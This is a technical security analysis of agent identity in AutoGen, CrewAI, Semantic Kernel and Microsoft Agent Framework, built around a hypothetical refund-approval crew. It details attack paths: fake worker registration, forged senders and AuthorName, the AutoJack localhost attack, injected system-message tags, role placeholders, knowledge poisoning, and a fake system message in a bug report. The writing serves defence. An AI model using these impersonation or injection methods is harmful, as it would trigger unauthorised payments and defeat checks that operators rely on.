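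A worker announces to the host which agent types it runs, and the host uses this information to decide where to deliver messages. Microsoft's design note *AutoGen Services* explains that the Python host keeps the register of agents in memory. Workers connect to the host over gRPC, a common system for calling functions in another process or on another machine.

The documentation shows no step in which a worker has to prove its identity. In Microsoft's *autogen_ext.runtimes.grpc* reference, a worker needs only the host's address, with optional settings for tracing, gRPC and the message format. The host takes an address and gRPC options. Neither has a setting for a password, token or certificate. In Python, gRPC encrypts a connection only if the program supplies credentials when opening it. These credentials are separate from the options that AutoGen accepts, so its default connections have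 neither authentication nor encryption.

GitHub's *need docs/bicep/etc for how to setup with full TLS between all nodes* (2024) is a request in AutoGen's issue tracker for instructions on using TLS, the standard encryption for network connections, throughout the system. The stated reason is to make AutoGen easier to use in production. The issue is still listed as open.

Workers have a client ID. According to Microsoft's notes on a code change, the server associates this ID with a worker when the worker opens its channel, and rejects calls from IDs it doesn't recognise. The ID helps the server keep its connections apart, but it isn't evidence of who operates the worker, because an attacker who opens a channel also gets a recognised ID.

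An attacker who can reach the host's port could therefore connect a worker and announce that it runs the type "approver". Microsoft requires types to be unique, which should prevent this while the real Approver's worker is registered. But the attacker might claim the type first by connecting before the real worker starts. The Payer would then send its questions to the attacker, so asking the Approver directly would no longer help.

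The attacker may not need to register the type. A worker's send and publish methods let the caller specify the sender, as in the single-process runtime, so a worker can send the Payer an approval that names the Approver as its sender. The host also accepts requests to add subscriptions, so an attacker could subscribe to broadcasts that contain customers' complaints.

An organization that uses this feature should put the host on a private network, behind a proxy that requires a certificate from each worker. This keeps outsiders from connecting, but a certificate for the Planner's worker does not stop its code from naming the Approver as the sender. To prevent that, the Approver would have to sign its approvals with a key that only its own process can read.

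Microsoft's examples run the host at "localhost", the address a computer uses for itself. Other machines can't connect to a service that listens only there. Developers often treat this as sufficient protection because they assume a request from the same machine must come from its owner.

### AutoJack

In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack it named AutoJack, which exploits this reasoning. It affected a development version of AutoGen Studio, a graphical interface for building and trying out AutoGen agents. If an agent on the developer's computer opened a malicious web page, the page could run programs on that computer. AutoGen Studio accepted the page's request because it appeared to come from the developer's own machine, so the attack didn't require forging an agent's name.

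The attack exploited the part of AutoGen Studio that handles the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP tools often run as separate programs that AutoGen Studio has to start. It accepted requests to start them over a WebSocket, a lasting connection that a web page can open. Three weaknesses together made this dangerous.

The first was the check on a request's origin. When a web page opens a WebSocket, the browser sends the page's origin, and AutoGen Studio accepted only origins on the local machine. This blocks a hostile page that the developer opens in an ordinary browser. According to Microsoft, it does not block a page in a browser that an agent controls, because whatever the agent loads "inherits the localhost identity".

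That explanation is incomplete because browsers normally derive the origin from the page's address, whichever machine they run on. A page from an attacker's website should therefore have failed the check in the agent's browser too. Microsoft reports that the full attack worked in a controlled test but does not explain why the page passed the check.

The second weakness was missing authentication. AutoGen Studio can require users to log in, for example through GitHub, but the code that enforces this skipped the MCP connection. The developers had intended the connection's own code to check the user, but it never did. Turning on the login therefore protected the rest of the application but not the MCP connection.

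The third weakness was that AutoGen Studio would start any program specified in the request, with the developer's privileges, because it did not check the program against a list of permitted tools.

To test the attack, Microsoft's researchers built a small AutoGen agent that summarises web pages and ran it on the same computer as AutoGen Studio. They gave it the address of a page they had prepared. Within seconds of the agent opening the page, AutoGen Studio launched the computer's calculator program. An attacker could have chosen a more harmful program and reached the agent through a comment on a legitimate news site.

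Microsoft calls the agent a confused deputy because the attacker used the agent's position on the machine to get past a barrier. Once the page was open, its code made the request, so the model could not have prevented the attack by recognising and ignoring every malicious instruction in the text.

AutoGen's maintainers fixed the flaw in commit b047730. AutoGen Studio now stores the details of the program on the server under a random identifier, and the WebSocket request can refer only to an identifier already stored there. The maintainers also removed the exception for MCP from the login check, but this has no effect for developers who leave the login turned off.

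The affected code never reached a release on the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which most Python developers install packages. Microsoft inspected AutoGen Studio 0.4.2.2, the current release at the time, and found no MCP connection in any of its 55 Python files. Earlier in the same post, Microsoft places the faulty login exception in the PyPI version, which doesn't fit with that search. Even if the exception was there, the release lacked the connection that the attack needs. The flaw exposed only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its main branch after the MCP feature was added and before the flaw was fixed. Microsoft reports no attacks on real users.

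The same conditions can arise elsewhere, because many development tools trust requests from their own machine. AutoGen's distributed host may meet them when it runs on localhost. A web page can't open a gRPC connection as easily as a WebSocket, but an agent that can run code could connect to the host and register a worker.

Microsoft advises developers to require authentication even for services that only local programs can reach, and to restrict which programs an MCP request can start. It also recommends running a browsing agent under a different user account from the developer's, or in a container or virtual machine. A separate user account limits which files and programs the agent can use, but the agent can normally still reach the developer's local services because both accounts share the same localhost. A container or virtual machine with its own network also removes direct access to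 those services.

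## CrewAI

In CrewAI, an agent's role is a job title such as "Refund Approver". Coworkers read the role to learn what the agent does, and CrewAI's code searches for the same text when a coworker hands the agent some work. AutoGen instead keeps the address that its runtime uses to deliver a message separate from the name that other agents' models read.

CrewAI is an open-source Python framework for building teams of agents, called crews. The developer gives the crew a list of tasks. In a sequential crew, the agents work through the list in order, each passing its result to the next. In a hierarchical crew, a manager agent hands out the work and checks the results. CrewAI also offers Flows, in which ordinary code determines the next step.

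### One text with several jobs

codehalwell's *Agent API reference*, an independent guide based on the source code of version 1.14.3a2, lists three required fields for an agent. The role is its job title, the goal is what it should achieve, and the backstory describes its persona. The shop's Approver might have the role "Refund Approver", the goal of approving only refunds that meet the policy, and the backstory of a strict auditor. CrewAI's *Agents* guide encourages developers to think of an agent as a team member with particular expertise.

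Real Python's *Coordinating Teams of AI Agents with CrewAI in Python* explains that all three fields influence how the agent behaves. They do so only because a model reads them. CrewAI's *Collaboration* guide suggests writing rules into the backstory, such as which coworker to consult about what, but code does not enforce these rules. An agent whose backstory tells it to escalate only serious problems to the Project Manager can still send the Project Manager anything.

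The role also has a function in the code, unlike the goal and the backstory. CrewAI shows it to agents that can delegate, uses it to find the recipient of a delegated task, and names the agent's collection of reference documents after it. In a copy of CrewAI's older tests on Glama, a configuration file assigns tasks to agents by role. One of codehalwell's logging examples prints the role beside each tool call. Changing the role can therefore alter the agent's instructions, the tasks it receives and its log entries at once.

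In CrewAI's older project layout, each agent has a role and a short key, set in a configuration file, that the task list uses to refer to it. Developers can confuse the two. In *Hierarchical Process*, a thread on CrewAI's forum, a developer told the manager to delegate using the exact key "report_writer", although that agent's role was "Content Writer". The call failed, but the correct role would have failed too, because the delegation tool's list of coworkers contained only the manager. Another participant attributed this to a bug in how hierarchical crews build the list.

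New projects keep each agent's definition in its own JSON file, according to CrewAI. An agent can also load its settings from a shared CrewAI repository, but values in the developer's code override them. Anyone who can edit these files or the repository may be able to rename an agent and rewrite its instructions, so both need the same protection as code.

### How one agent delegates to another

An agent can delegate only if the developer turns on the `allow_delegation` setting, which is off by default. The agent then receives two tools, "Delegate work to coworker" and "Ask question to coworker". Suppose the Planner has these tools and is about to send a case to the Approver.

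1. CrewAI writes the coworkers' roles into the description of each tool, so the Planner's model sees a list that includes "Refund Approver".
2. The model outputs a tool call with three strings: the task, some context and the coworker's role.
3. The tool compares the third string with the roles on its list.
4. If no role matches, the tool returns an error that lists the valid options, and the model can try again.
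5. If a role matches, that agent does the work, and its answer returns to the Planner as the result of the tool call.

The comparison is meant to ignore differences in case and spacing. CrewAI's developers relaxed it after a report (issue 1503) that the matching was too strict. Their test creates agents called " Researcher " and "SENIOR WRITER", but it replaces the work with a stand-in and checks only the tool descriptions, so it would pass even if the matching were still strict. A log in another forum thread, *Coworker mentioned not found*, gives a little more support, because its error lists the "Project Manager Agent" in lower case, which suggests that the tool had converted the role before comparing it.

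The error for unknown roles has a security benefit. If text injected into a complaint takes over the Planner's model, the model can't create a false Approver by writing a new name into the tool call.

The Planner's model can still choose any agent on the list, including the Payer. It could ask the Payer to refund the order and write in the context that the Refund Approver has agreed. None of the three arguments identifies the agent that made the call or carries the Approver's original answer, so the Payer's model would have to rely on the Planner's claim. As with LangChain's example handoff tool, the attack doesn't require forging a sender field.

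To prevent this, the shop needs to turn off allow_delegation for the Planner. The setting only controls whether an agent can send work, so turning it off for the Payer would not stop the Payer from receiving it. In the tests on Glama, the Researcher and the Senior Writer both have delegation turned off but still appear on the manager's list of coworkers.

A manager in a hierarchical crew needs to delegate, but the developer can limit which agents it can delegate to. In the same tests, the manager's tools list every worker when a task has no assigned agent, and only the assigned agent when it has one. If the shop assigns the task of reading complaints to the Planner, the manager can't delegate to the Payer during that task.

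As in LangChain and AutoGen, the Payer gets better evidence if it consults the Approver directly. It can do this with "Ask question to coworker" if the developer gives it the delegation tools. But the Payer's model has to call the tool, and the role it enters has to resolve to the real Approver.

### Two agents with the same role

If two agents in a crew have the role "Refund Approver", the delegation tool's coworker string can't distinguish them, and neither can its other arguments. To improve collaboration, CrewAI's guide advises against overlapping or vague roles, but it doesn't explain which of two agents with the same role receives a task. If the tool takes the first match, the task goes to whichever of the two the developer listed first.

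A supplier could exploit this by giving the agent it sells to the shop the role "Refund Approver". If the tool picks that agent, the agent receives the Payer's question and any customer data in the context, and can answer yes. A log that records only roles looks normal because the agent has the expected role.

Developers can guard against this by having the program refuse to start when two roles match. AutoGen makes a similar check on the names in a team. In CrewAI, the check should first convert the roles to lower case and remove extra spaces, as the delegation tool apparently does. Otherwise the check would accept "refund approver" and "Refund Approver" as different roles, while the delegation tool would treat them as the same.

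Agents with the same role may also share reference documents. CrewAI lets a developer attach knowledge to an agent, such as a PDF of the shop's refund policy, and stores it in a searchable collection. codehalwell reports that CrewAI names this collection after the agent's role. If so, two agents with the role "Refund Approver" that use the same storage would search the same collection, unless CrewAI separates them in some other way.

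In that case, a supplier's agent could bring a document that allows refunds without proof of purchase, and the shop's real Approver might retrieve that document when looking up the policy. The Approver would then approve refunds based on a false rule. Checking the sender's identity would not catch this, because the approval would really come from the Approver. The shop could reduce the risk by giving outside suppliers' agents unique roles and separate storage.

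### Roles filled in from outside data

An agent's role, goal and backstory can contain placeholders, which CrewAI replaces when the run begins. One of CrewAI's example projects has an agent with the role "{topic} Senior Data Researcher". Its start script supplies "AI Agents" as the topic, so the agent becomes the "AI Agents Senior Data Researcher".

This is convenient for developers who reuse a crew, but it can let a customer influence an agent's name. Suppose the shop has an agent with the role "{category} Approver", which checks whether a product belongs in the category the customer selected. If the web form accepts any text and a customer enters "Refund", the crew has a second "Refund Approver".

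The customer could also enter a longer text containing instructions. By default, CrewAI puts an agent's role in the model's system message, so customer text that becomes part of the role can gain more authority than it would have in a complaint. The text can also reach other agents, because their delegation tools list the role. An early version of CrewAI's code, in Hugging Face's *agent tools*, joins the roles with commas and does not escape them, so a role that contains a comma can look like two coworkers. The newer tests on Glama show the same comma-separated list.

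Placeholders can also cause errors without an attacker. *How you define the Manager agent in the Crew* includes a log in which a role still contains "{topic}" during the run and the model wrote only "Content Director" as the coworker. A comparison that ignores only case and spacing would reject that name.

The simplest fix is to keep roles constant and put run-time values in the task description. If a role has to vary, the program should choose the value from a fixed list. Text in a task description can't rename an agent, though it can still mislead the model.

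### Letting code check the approval

A sequential crew gives the shop some protection. The developer sets the order of the tasks, so text in a complaint can't remove the Approver's turn. But a fixed order doesn't make the Approver's answer binding. The payment task still comes next after a refusal, and the Payer's model has to read the refusal correctly.

CrewAI has a type of task that runs only if a function returns true. The function receives a task output, which contains the text of a result and the name of the agent that produced it. The shop's function could check that the Approver returned exactly the agreed value in a separate field. A Flow can do the same check with ordinary code between the approval and the payment.

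As with LangChain's name field, a customer's text can't normally change the agent's name in a task output, but hostile code can forge it. CrewAI's own tests create an output from a "mocked agent" that doesn't exist in the crew.

The shop can also limit when the Payer can pay. According to codehalwell's *Tools, @tool decorator, and MCP*, tools attached to a task replace the agent's usual tools for that task. The developer could leave the payment tool out of the Payer's own list and attach it only to the payment task, which runs after the code has checked the approval. If the Planner delegates another job to the Payer, the Payer should not have the tool.

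In CrewAI, a guardrail is a check on an agent's output. The developer can write the check as a function or describe it in words. If it is described in words, the agent judges whether its own output passes. That may be enough for checking the style of a blog post, but a payment check should be a function, because the customer's complaint may have misled the agent.

CrewAI's example code for monitoring collaboration makes the same mistake as AutoGen's examples. It reports a delegation whenever an agent's output contains the tool name "Delegate work to coworker", even in a quotation. It could also miss a real delegation if the output didn't include that name.

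CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix in version 1.15.18, from August 27, that keeps message roles when a program starts an agent with an existing conversation. In earlier versions, the agent could evidently lose the labels that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Version 1.15.19, from September 4, runs hooks on every model call and makes sure a refusal takes effect. Hooks are functions that the developer adds to inspect or block a step. Anyone who relies on them to stop a call should use this version or a later one.

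### Fingerprints

CrewAI gives each agent, task and crew a fingerprint when the program creates it. According to CrewAI's *Fingerprinting* guide, a fingerprint consists of a UUID (a long identifier that is very unlikely to occur twice by chance), the time of creation, and metadata such as a version number or department. Each agent has an object called SecurityConfig, which contains its fingerprint.

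CrewAI generates a fingerprint's UUID and creation time automatically, and according to the guide, developers can't set them by hand. Developers can edit the metadata freely, so a program could label the Planner's fingerprint with the department "Approvals" even if the Planner had no authority to approve refunds.

The guide lists auditing as one use of fingerprints. If two agents have the role "Refund Approver", their automatically generated UUIDs still differ, so an investigator can tell which of them answered, provided the program logs the UUID. The log in codehalwell's example prints only the role, so it wouldn't distinguish the two agents.

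The guide's list also includes "ensuring component identity integrity", which overstates what the fingerprint can do. In security, a fingerprint is usually a short value calculated from some content, such as a public key, and it changes when the content changes. In the guide's own example, CrewAI's fingerprint, a UUID, stays the same after an agent is given a new goal. If hostile code rewrote the Approver's goal so that it approved everything, the fingerprint would not reveal the change.

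Developers can also generate a fingerprint from a seed, a text string such as "my-agent-id". The same seed always produces the same UUID. This could help a developer follow one agent through many runs, since the automatic UUID changes each time the program creates the agent. But anyone who knows the seed can produce the same UUID on another computer. If the shop used "refund-approver" as the seed, an attacker could guess it.

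A secret, random seed would prevent an attacker from guessing the UUID, but anyone who can read the logs could still copy it, as with any other audit identifier. A fingerprint does not authenticate an agent because it contains no private key for signing messages.

Seeds can also weaken the audit trail. If a developer gives two agents the same seed, they have the same UUID in the log. Different creation times may help an investigator tell them apart, but the same agent also gets a new creation time when the program restarts and creates it again.

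### Proposals for verifiable credentials

In issue 5019 on CrewAI's GitHub tracker, the developers of AgentID, an open-source identity system for agents, warned that a rogue agent could join a crew or impersonate a legitimate member. They also said that crews spanning several organizations had no standard way to verify who was authorized to take part. They proposed that each agent carry a certificate to prove its identity, which others could check before accepting delegated work.

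AgentID's developers had already published a CrewAI plugin with four tools. One registers an agent and obtains a signed certificate for it, a second verifies another agent's certificate, a third searches for verified agents by role or capability, and the fourth sets up a trusted connection between two agents. The certificates use ECDSA P-256, a widely used method for digital signatures. AgentID also keeps a registry of agents and gives them trust scores. The developers offered to add AgentID to CrewAI's core or maintain it as an officially supported extension.

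The issue was partly promotional. AgentID made almost the same proposal to ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company. However, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a paper from November by other researchers, also finds that neither CrewAI nor its main competitors give an agent an identity that another framework can verify. CrewAI's changelog for late June to September 9, 2026 lists no credentials for agents.

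The paper adds that this doesn't matter inside one deployment, because every agent there is trusted by default. The refund system is a counterexample, because all its agents belong to the shop and the default trust lets the Planner pass a false approval to the Payer. Credentials are more urgent between organizations, but a single crew can also need evidence of who approved what.

AgentID's plugin would provide that evidence only if the agents used it. It offers verification as a tool, and a model normally decides when to call its tools. An attacker who has tricked the Payer's model into acting as if the Approver had already agreed may also get it to skip verification. It would be safer for the delegation code to verify the certificate before the recipient's model sees the task. Even then, hostile code in the same process might be able to read the Approver's private key.

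CrewAI can pause a run until a person responds. According to *HDP* (human delegation provenance), a proposal posted on CrewAI's forum, the agent can't tell an authorized person's answer from an injected one. HDP's developers submitted an example for CrewAI as pull request 5135.

A commenter on the post asks how HDP separates proof of who approved an action from proof of what they approved, and suggests that for a payment, the amount, merchant, time window and agent's identity all matter. Similarly, if the shop's Approver signs only the word "yes", an attacker can attach a genuine signature for a small refund to a much larger one. The signature should cover the order number and the amount, and an expiry time would limit how long an attacker could reuse it.

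### API keys and the commercial platform

CrewAI tells developers to put their API keys in a .env file, which the program loads as environment variables. As in LangChain, the Planner's code can then read the payment key as easily as the Payer's code can. In *Building CrewAI agents*, a forum thread from June 2025, a developer asked how to manage keys and agent identities. One reply recommended .env, and the developer objected that this might do for a prototype but not for production.

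A tool can declare which environment variables it needs. codehalwell notes that this declaration is only a hint for CrewAI's platform and enforces nothing while the program runs, even though it looks like a permission.

The developer can give an agent its own credential for some services. CrewAI agents can connect to remote tools through MCP, and each connection can send its own access token. The shop could give only the Payer's connection a token for the payment service, and limit that connection to certain tools, such as one that issues refunds but can't change bank details. CrewAI has separate settings for remote agents that connect through A2A.

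CrewAI version 1.15.0, from June 2026, fixed the permissions on credential files so that only their owner can open them. This protects the keys from other users of the same computer, but not from a hostile package inside the crew.

The company also sells a commercial platform, CrewAI AMP Suite, which adds managed deployment, monitoring, governance and support. Customers can run it in the cloud or on their own machines. It logs and traces what agents do, and its Agent Control Plane lets an organization set policies, including cost limits. CrewAI advertises "advanced security" in its description of the suite but doesn't mention a way for one agent in a crew to authenticate another.

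## Semantic Kernel and its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's older library for adding language models to ordinary programs. Its central object, the kernel, holds plugins (groups of tools) and the connections to models. The software company Atlan dates the launch to March 2023. Microsoft added agents in August 2024. Its *Introducing enterprise multi-agent support in Semantic Kernel* (2024) explains that customers wanted AutoGen's group chats in their products, but AutoGen was a research project not built for production. The Semantic Kernel team therefore copied most of AutoGen's patterns.

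For about a year, Microsoft offered two frameworks with similar group chats, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. On October 1, 2025, it announced Microsoft Agent Framework, which replaces both (Microsoft, 2025). The team behind the older frameworks built it, and Microsoft tells developers to think of it as Semantic Kernel 2.0.

Microsoft released version 1.0 of Agent Framework for Python and .NET (the platform for C# programs) on April 3, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft says the separate Python package for group chats and other multi-agent patterns reached 1.0 in July. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists 1.26.0 for Python and 1.28.0 for .NET as the current versions as of mid-November.

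Semantic Kernel and AutoGen are in maintenance mode. In a statement in VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, Microsoft promised both frameworks bug fixes and security patches but no new features. It also committed to supporting Semantic Kernel 1.x for at least one year after Agent Framework's general release, so until at least April 2027. That commitment doesn't cover AutoGen, which the community now maintains. Semantic Kernel is still receiving changes. Meterian lists 1.79.0 as its latest release, and Atlan recorded a code update on September 18, 2026.

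### The agent's name and AuthorName

A Semantic Kernel agent has a name, such as "approver", and a separate ID. The Python version accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in a name. A name therefore can't contain the comma that makes one CrewAI role look like two coworkers, or the colon that ends a speaker's name in AutoGen's transcript.

Agent Framework's developers added a step that cleans up agent names, listed as "Sanitize agent name" in NewReleases' *github microsoft/agent-framework dotnet-1.0.0-preview.251016.1*. This step could turn two different names, such as "refund approver" and "refund/approver", into the same one, so a program should check for duplicates afterwards, as in CrewAI.

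Each message has a role and an optional field called AuthorName. *Semantic Kernel のマルチエージェント AI 機能入門してみよう その 2*, a Japanese developer's walkthrough of the source code as of September 2024, shows that after the model answers, the standard agent's code writes the agent's own name into AuthorName, replacing anything already there. The code does the same for messages that record tool calls. So, as in LangChain and AutoGen, injected text that takes over the Planner's model can't change the author name on the Planner's messages to "approver".

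However, AuthorName is an ordinary property that any code holding the message can change. A custom agent has to set the property itself. When Semantic Kernel passes earlier messages to an agent, it adds them to the agent's history without checking the author names. As in AutoGen, customers can also set AuthorName if the application accepts message objects from the browser.

In the 2024 code, a group chat identifies its members by ID, so two agents called "approver" can join the same chat if their IDs differ, and their messages will have the same AuthorName. The calling code can also add a new agent to a running chat by giving it a turn.

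Semantic Kernel can wrap a whole chat as a single agent in another chat. Suppose the refund shop buys a fraud-checking team from a supplier and adds it this way. In "nested" mode, only the team's last message enters the shop's chat, and Semantic Kernel replaces the message's AuthorName with the name of the wrapped team. In "flat" mode, every message enters with its original AuthorName, so if the supplier's team has an agent called "approver", that agent's messages look as if they came from the shop's Approver. The shop should use nested mode and choose the team's name itself.

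### How a group chat manager knows who spoke

The group chat manager is the code that decides which agent speaks next and when the chat ends. *Custom Semantic Kernel Agent Stuck in GroupChatOrchestration After Yield Return* (Hammoud, 2025) describes a custom agent, FastRagAgent, that worked alone but made a group chat hang. The agent got search results from another component and returned them with the AuthorName "SemanticSearchAgent".

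A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that the manager uses the message's role and author name to identify which agent just spoke. If the name doesn't match the agent the manager selected, the chat doesn't advance correctly. The moderator recommended setting AuthorName to the agent's own name.

The moderator listed three other possible causes, and Hammoud didn't report which was responsible. But the code does show who can set AuthorName. Hammoud set it for an innocent reason, to credit the component that did the search, and a hostile supplier could set it to "approver" in the same way. The chat hanging on a mismatch can't be relied on as a security check, because a developer's custom manager might accept any message labelled "approver".

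Semantic Kernel's older group chat gives developers a better way to identify the agent that has just run. It passes that agent object, along with the message history, to the function that decides whether to end the chat. Microsoft's 2024 example uses this to let only the reviewing agent end the chat. A false AuthorName can't change the object, because the group chat selected it. The shop could do the same for payments by recording which agent the program called and continuing only if it was the Approver.

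In Agent Framework, a developer can let an orchestrator agent choose the speakers or write a function that returns the next speaker's name. According to Releasebot, the Python version has rejected names that don't belong to the chat since release 1.21.0 on October 8. This check catches invented agents but doesn't detect when the wrong real agent is chosen.

Agent Framework's official example also uses message roles to decide when to stop. It ends the chat after four messages with the role "assistant" if the orchestrator hasn't already ended it. If the shop's application accepted message objects from the browser, a customer could submit four such messages and end the chat before the Approver had a turn.

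### Issue 1413

Before the Payer's turn, Agent Framework's .NET group chat changes the other agents' assistant messages into user messages, presumably so that the Payer's model doesn't process them as its own earlier answers. During the turn, the Approver's answer therefore has the same role as the customer's complaint, and AuthorName is needed to tell them apart. The group chat changes the roles back afterwards.

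In the first weeks of the public preview, the developer ltwlf reported that this process could lose the name (*Agent AuthorName not preserved during group chat role-switching*, issue 1413 on Agent Framework's GitHub tracker). ltwlf's custom manager read AuthorName to decide who should speak next. Sometimes a message from "agentA" reached the manager with the name "facilitator", another wrong name or no name, and the manager then chose the wrong agent.

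The same workflow could succeed on one run and fail on the next, and chats with five or more agents failed more often. ltwlf suspected a race condition (an error that depends on the order in which parts of a program finish), in which one part read or restored a message while another was still changing it.

The events Agent Framework sends during a run still had the correct names. Only the history that the manager received was wrong. An investigator reading a log of those events would see the right agents speaking and have no explanation for the manager's choice. In AutoGen, by contrast, the runtime copies the false sender into the log as well.

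In the refund system, a missing name could cause errors even without an attack. If the Approver's yes arrived under the Planner's name, the manager would hold back a legitimate refund. If the Planner's proposal arrived under the Approver's name, the manager could give the Payer a turn without approval.

A lost author name can mislead people too. Microsoft's example program for version 1.0 prints "user" before any message without an author name. A program that did the same would show an agent's message as the customer's if the agent's name had been lost.

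The accident shows why a program shouldn't route work by a label that other code can edit. AuthorName is attached to a message object that the framework itself changes during normal operation, so even non-malicious code can corrupt it. Because the manager calls each agent, it can record which one it called, in a separate place that no agent or message conversion can change. It then doesn't need to infer the speaker from the message.

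ltwlf reported two related problems. The code compared agent names with exact capitalisation, so "Approver" and "approver" didn't match. It also used an agent's DisplayName for routing instead of its more stable Name, which mixes up two of the identities that a secure system should keep apart.

There is no public confirmation that Microsoft fixed the fault. ltwlf planned to submit a fix, but the issue has no linked pull request (a proposed code change). The .NET release notes for October 16, October 28 and November 4, 2025 don't mention the issue, though they include changes in the same area. According to NewReleases, the October 28 release added "Concurrency Support for Orchestrations", and the November 4 release stopped adding unknown author names to output messages. The concurrency change might have removed a race condition.

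A day later, Microsoft extended the use of DisplayName instead of ending it. A change listed on NewReleases made it the identifier of the component that runs an agent in a workflow. Microsoft had deleted the property by January 2026. Developers who still route by AuthorName should test their own version with many agents and repeated runs, because an intermittent fault may not appear in a single run.

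### Forged roles in prompt templates

Semantic Kernel also lets developers write a conversation as text with markup, which may give customers another way to forge a role. The developer puts each message inside a message tag that specifies its role, and uses placeholders for values the program will insert. Semantic Kernel fills in the placeholders and then splits the text into messages. If an inserted value contains its own message tags, Semantic Kernel could treat them as the developer's when it splits the text.

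Suppose the Payer's template has a system message with the refund rules and a user message with a placeholder for the complaint. A customer writes that a mug arrived broken, then adds a tag that closes the user message, a tag that opens a system message, and the sentence "The Approver has approved this refund."

Without protection, Semantic Kernel would split the complaint into two messages. The Payer's model would receive a short user message about a mug, followed by a system message that reports an approval. The model could not detect the forgery, because the second message really would have the system role.

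By default, Semantic Kernel prevents this by encoding inserted values. It replaces the angle brackets in the complaint with the codes `&lt;` and `&gt;`, so the splitting step finds no tags there and the whole complaint stays in one user message. Semantic Kernel then turns the codes back into angle brackets, and the model reads exactly what the customer typed, under the correct role. Semantic Kernel does the same with text that a template gets by calling a function.

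LangChain's inline name tags lack this kind of escaping. But encoding protects only the role, so the false sentence about the approval remains in the complaint, and the model may still treat it as true.

Developers can turn the encoding off with the setting AllowDangerouslySetContent in C# or allow_dangerously_set_content in Python. This can be legitimate, for instance when a program inserts an earlier conversation that already has message tags, because encoding would turn the whole conversation into one block of text. But if that conversation includes the customer's complaint, any tags in the complaint also take effect.

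The shop should leave the setting off for anything that a customer, a web page or another agent can influence. To insert a formatted conversation, it can turn off the encoding for that variable alone and encode the text of each message before adding the tags. It could also build the conversation from message objects, which avoids the splitting step.

### FIDES

Correct roles don't stop the Payer from acting on a false claim in a user message, but an Agent Framework feature called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) can. Microsoft based it on a paper by Costa and colleagues. FIDES attaches trust labels to content, and ordinary code checks the labels before a tool runs, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. It is experimental and so far works only in Python.

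Each piece of content has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is public, private or user identity, which is the strictest level and covers personal data and credentials. When FIDES combines pieces of content, the result gets the strictest value of each label. One untrusted paragraph therefore makes the whole conversation untrusted for the rest of the run, unless the developer removes the paragraph.

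The developer labels the sources of data and sets limits on the tools. In the refund system, the tool that fetches complaints would label them untrusted, and the payment tool would be set not to accept untrusted content. FIDES then blocks any payment once the agent has a complaint in its conversation. The developer can also give a tool a maximum confidentiality level, which prevents it from sending out secrets.

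Microsoft illustrates this with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker submits a report that ends with a fake system message. The message says that the user is a maintainer who has authorised the agent to read a file of secrets, and tells the agent to post the contents as a public comment. The agent may act on this and open the file, which FIDES allows. But the contents are labelled private, so FIDES blocks the comment. If the message had told the agent to change a file, FIDES would have blocked the change too, because the bug report is untrusted.

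Microsoft's guide is inconsistent about tools that don't declare whether they accept untrusted content. It describes a list of tools that may run in an untrusted conversation, which implies that other tools may not. But in the example, the tool that reads files runs even though it isn't on the list. The shop should therefore explicitly declare that its payment tool doesn't accept untrusted content.

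By default, FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the agent's model. It stores the result of a tool call elsewhere and gives the model only a reference to it. If the agent needs to know what a complaint says, it can have a second model, which has no tools, summarise it. The second model might repeat the customer's false approval, but it can't make a payment, and FIDES still treats its summary as untrusted.

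#### Which impersonations FIDES stops

With these settings, a customer can't trigger a payment by imitating the Approver in a complaint, whether with a name tag, a line in a transcript or a fake system message. Even if the imitation leads the Payer's model to call the payment tool, the tool rejects the call.

The same rule also blocks genuine refunds, because every case begins with a complaint. Developers can configure FIDES to let a person approve a blocked action instead of refusing it outright. The person sees the tool's name and the label that caused the block. If every refund needs approval, staff may soon start approving requests without checking them.

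A better design gives the Payer a separate conversation that contains only the order number, the amount and the Approver's decision. But the Approver based that decision on an untrusted complaint, so under the combining rule the decision is also untrusted. The developer has to override the rule, for example by wrapping the Approver in a tool and declaring the tool's output trusted. The tool should return only yes or no, to keep the customer's text out of the Payer's conversation. The shop then relies on the Approver's judgement, which injected text might have corrupted.

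The labels record how much to trust content, but not which agent wrote it. If the developer treats messages from all the shop's agents as trusted, the Planner can claim to be the Approver and FIDES will allow the payment. Hostile code inside the process can label its own text as trusted or bypass FIDES, as it can bypass any other check that shares its memory.

FIDES treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted but other unlabelled content as trusted, a gap that developers could easily overlook. A complaint that the shop's agent fetches with a tool is therefore untrusted by default. If the web application instead puts the same complaint in the opening user message, FIDES treats it as trusted unless the application labels it untrusted.

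Microsoft's guide explains the labels using a single agent and its tools. In a group chat, the Planner may quote a complaint in a message to the Payer, so a developer should test whether the quoted complaint keeps its label.

A message might also lose its label when a program saves a conversation and loads it again. Python version 1.26.0, from November 13, 2026, treats reloaded messages without labels more cautiously, according to Releasebot. It also ties each human approval to the exact tool call the person saw, so an approval for one payment can't authorise another.

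An earlier fix, released in Python version 1.22.0 on October 15, addressed approvals forged from the browser. Agent Framework can connect to web pages through a protocol called AG-UI, which lets the page and the agent share some data. The fix prevented the page's data from replacing the record of which tool calls a person had approved. Before that, a customer might have been able to mark a payment as approved by tampering with the page's data, without impersonating any agent.

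### Azure credentials

Agents built with either framework often use models hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In Semantic Kernel, the kernel holds the connection to the model. Microsoft's example from 2024 puts an Azure API key into a kernel and then gives the kernel to an agent. A developer can make a separate kernel with its own key for each agent, or have all the agents share one kernel.

The examples for Agent Framework use an Azure login instead of a key. In Microsoft's example for version 1.0, a writer agent and a reviewer agent work on an advertising slogan. The program gives both agents the same client for the model service, with one credential. The credential comes from Azure's command-line tool, where the developer has already signed in. Azure therefore receives every request under the developer's identity, and the credential doesn't show whether the writer or the reviewer made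 it.

This is convenient on a developer's own computer, but it gives the agents whatever access the developer has. As a result, a program that could send requests to DevUI, Agent Framework's local browser-based debugging interface, might use the developer's login through the agents. Microsoft tightened the .NET version's checks on local requests in October, four months after it described the AutoJack attack on AutoGen Studio.

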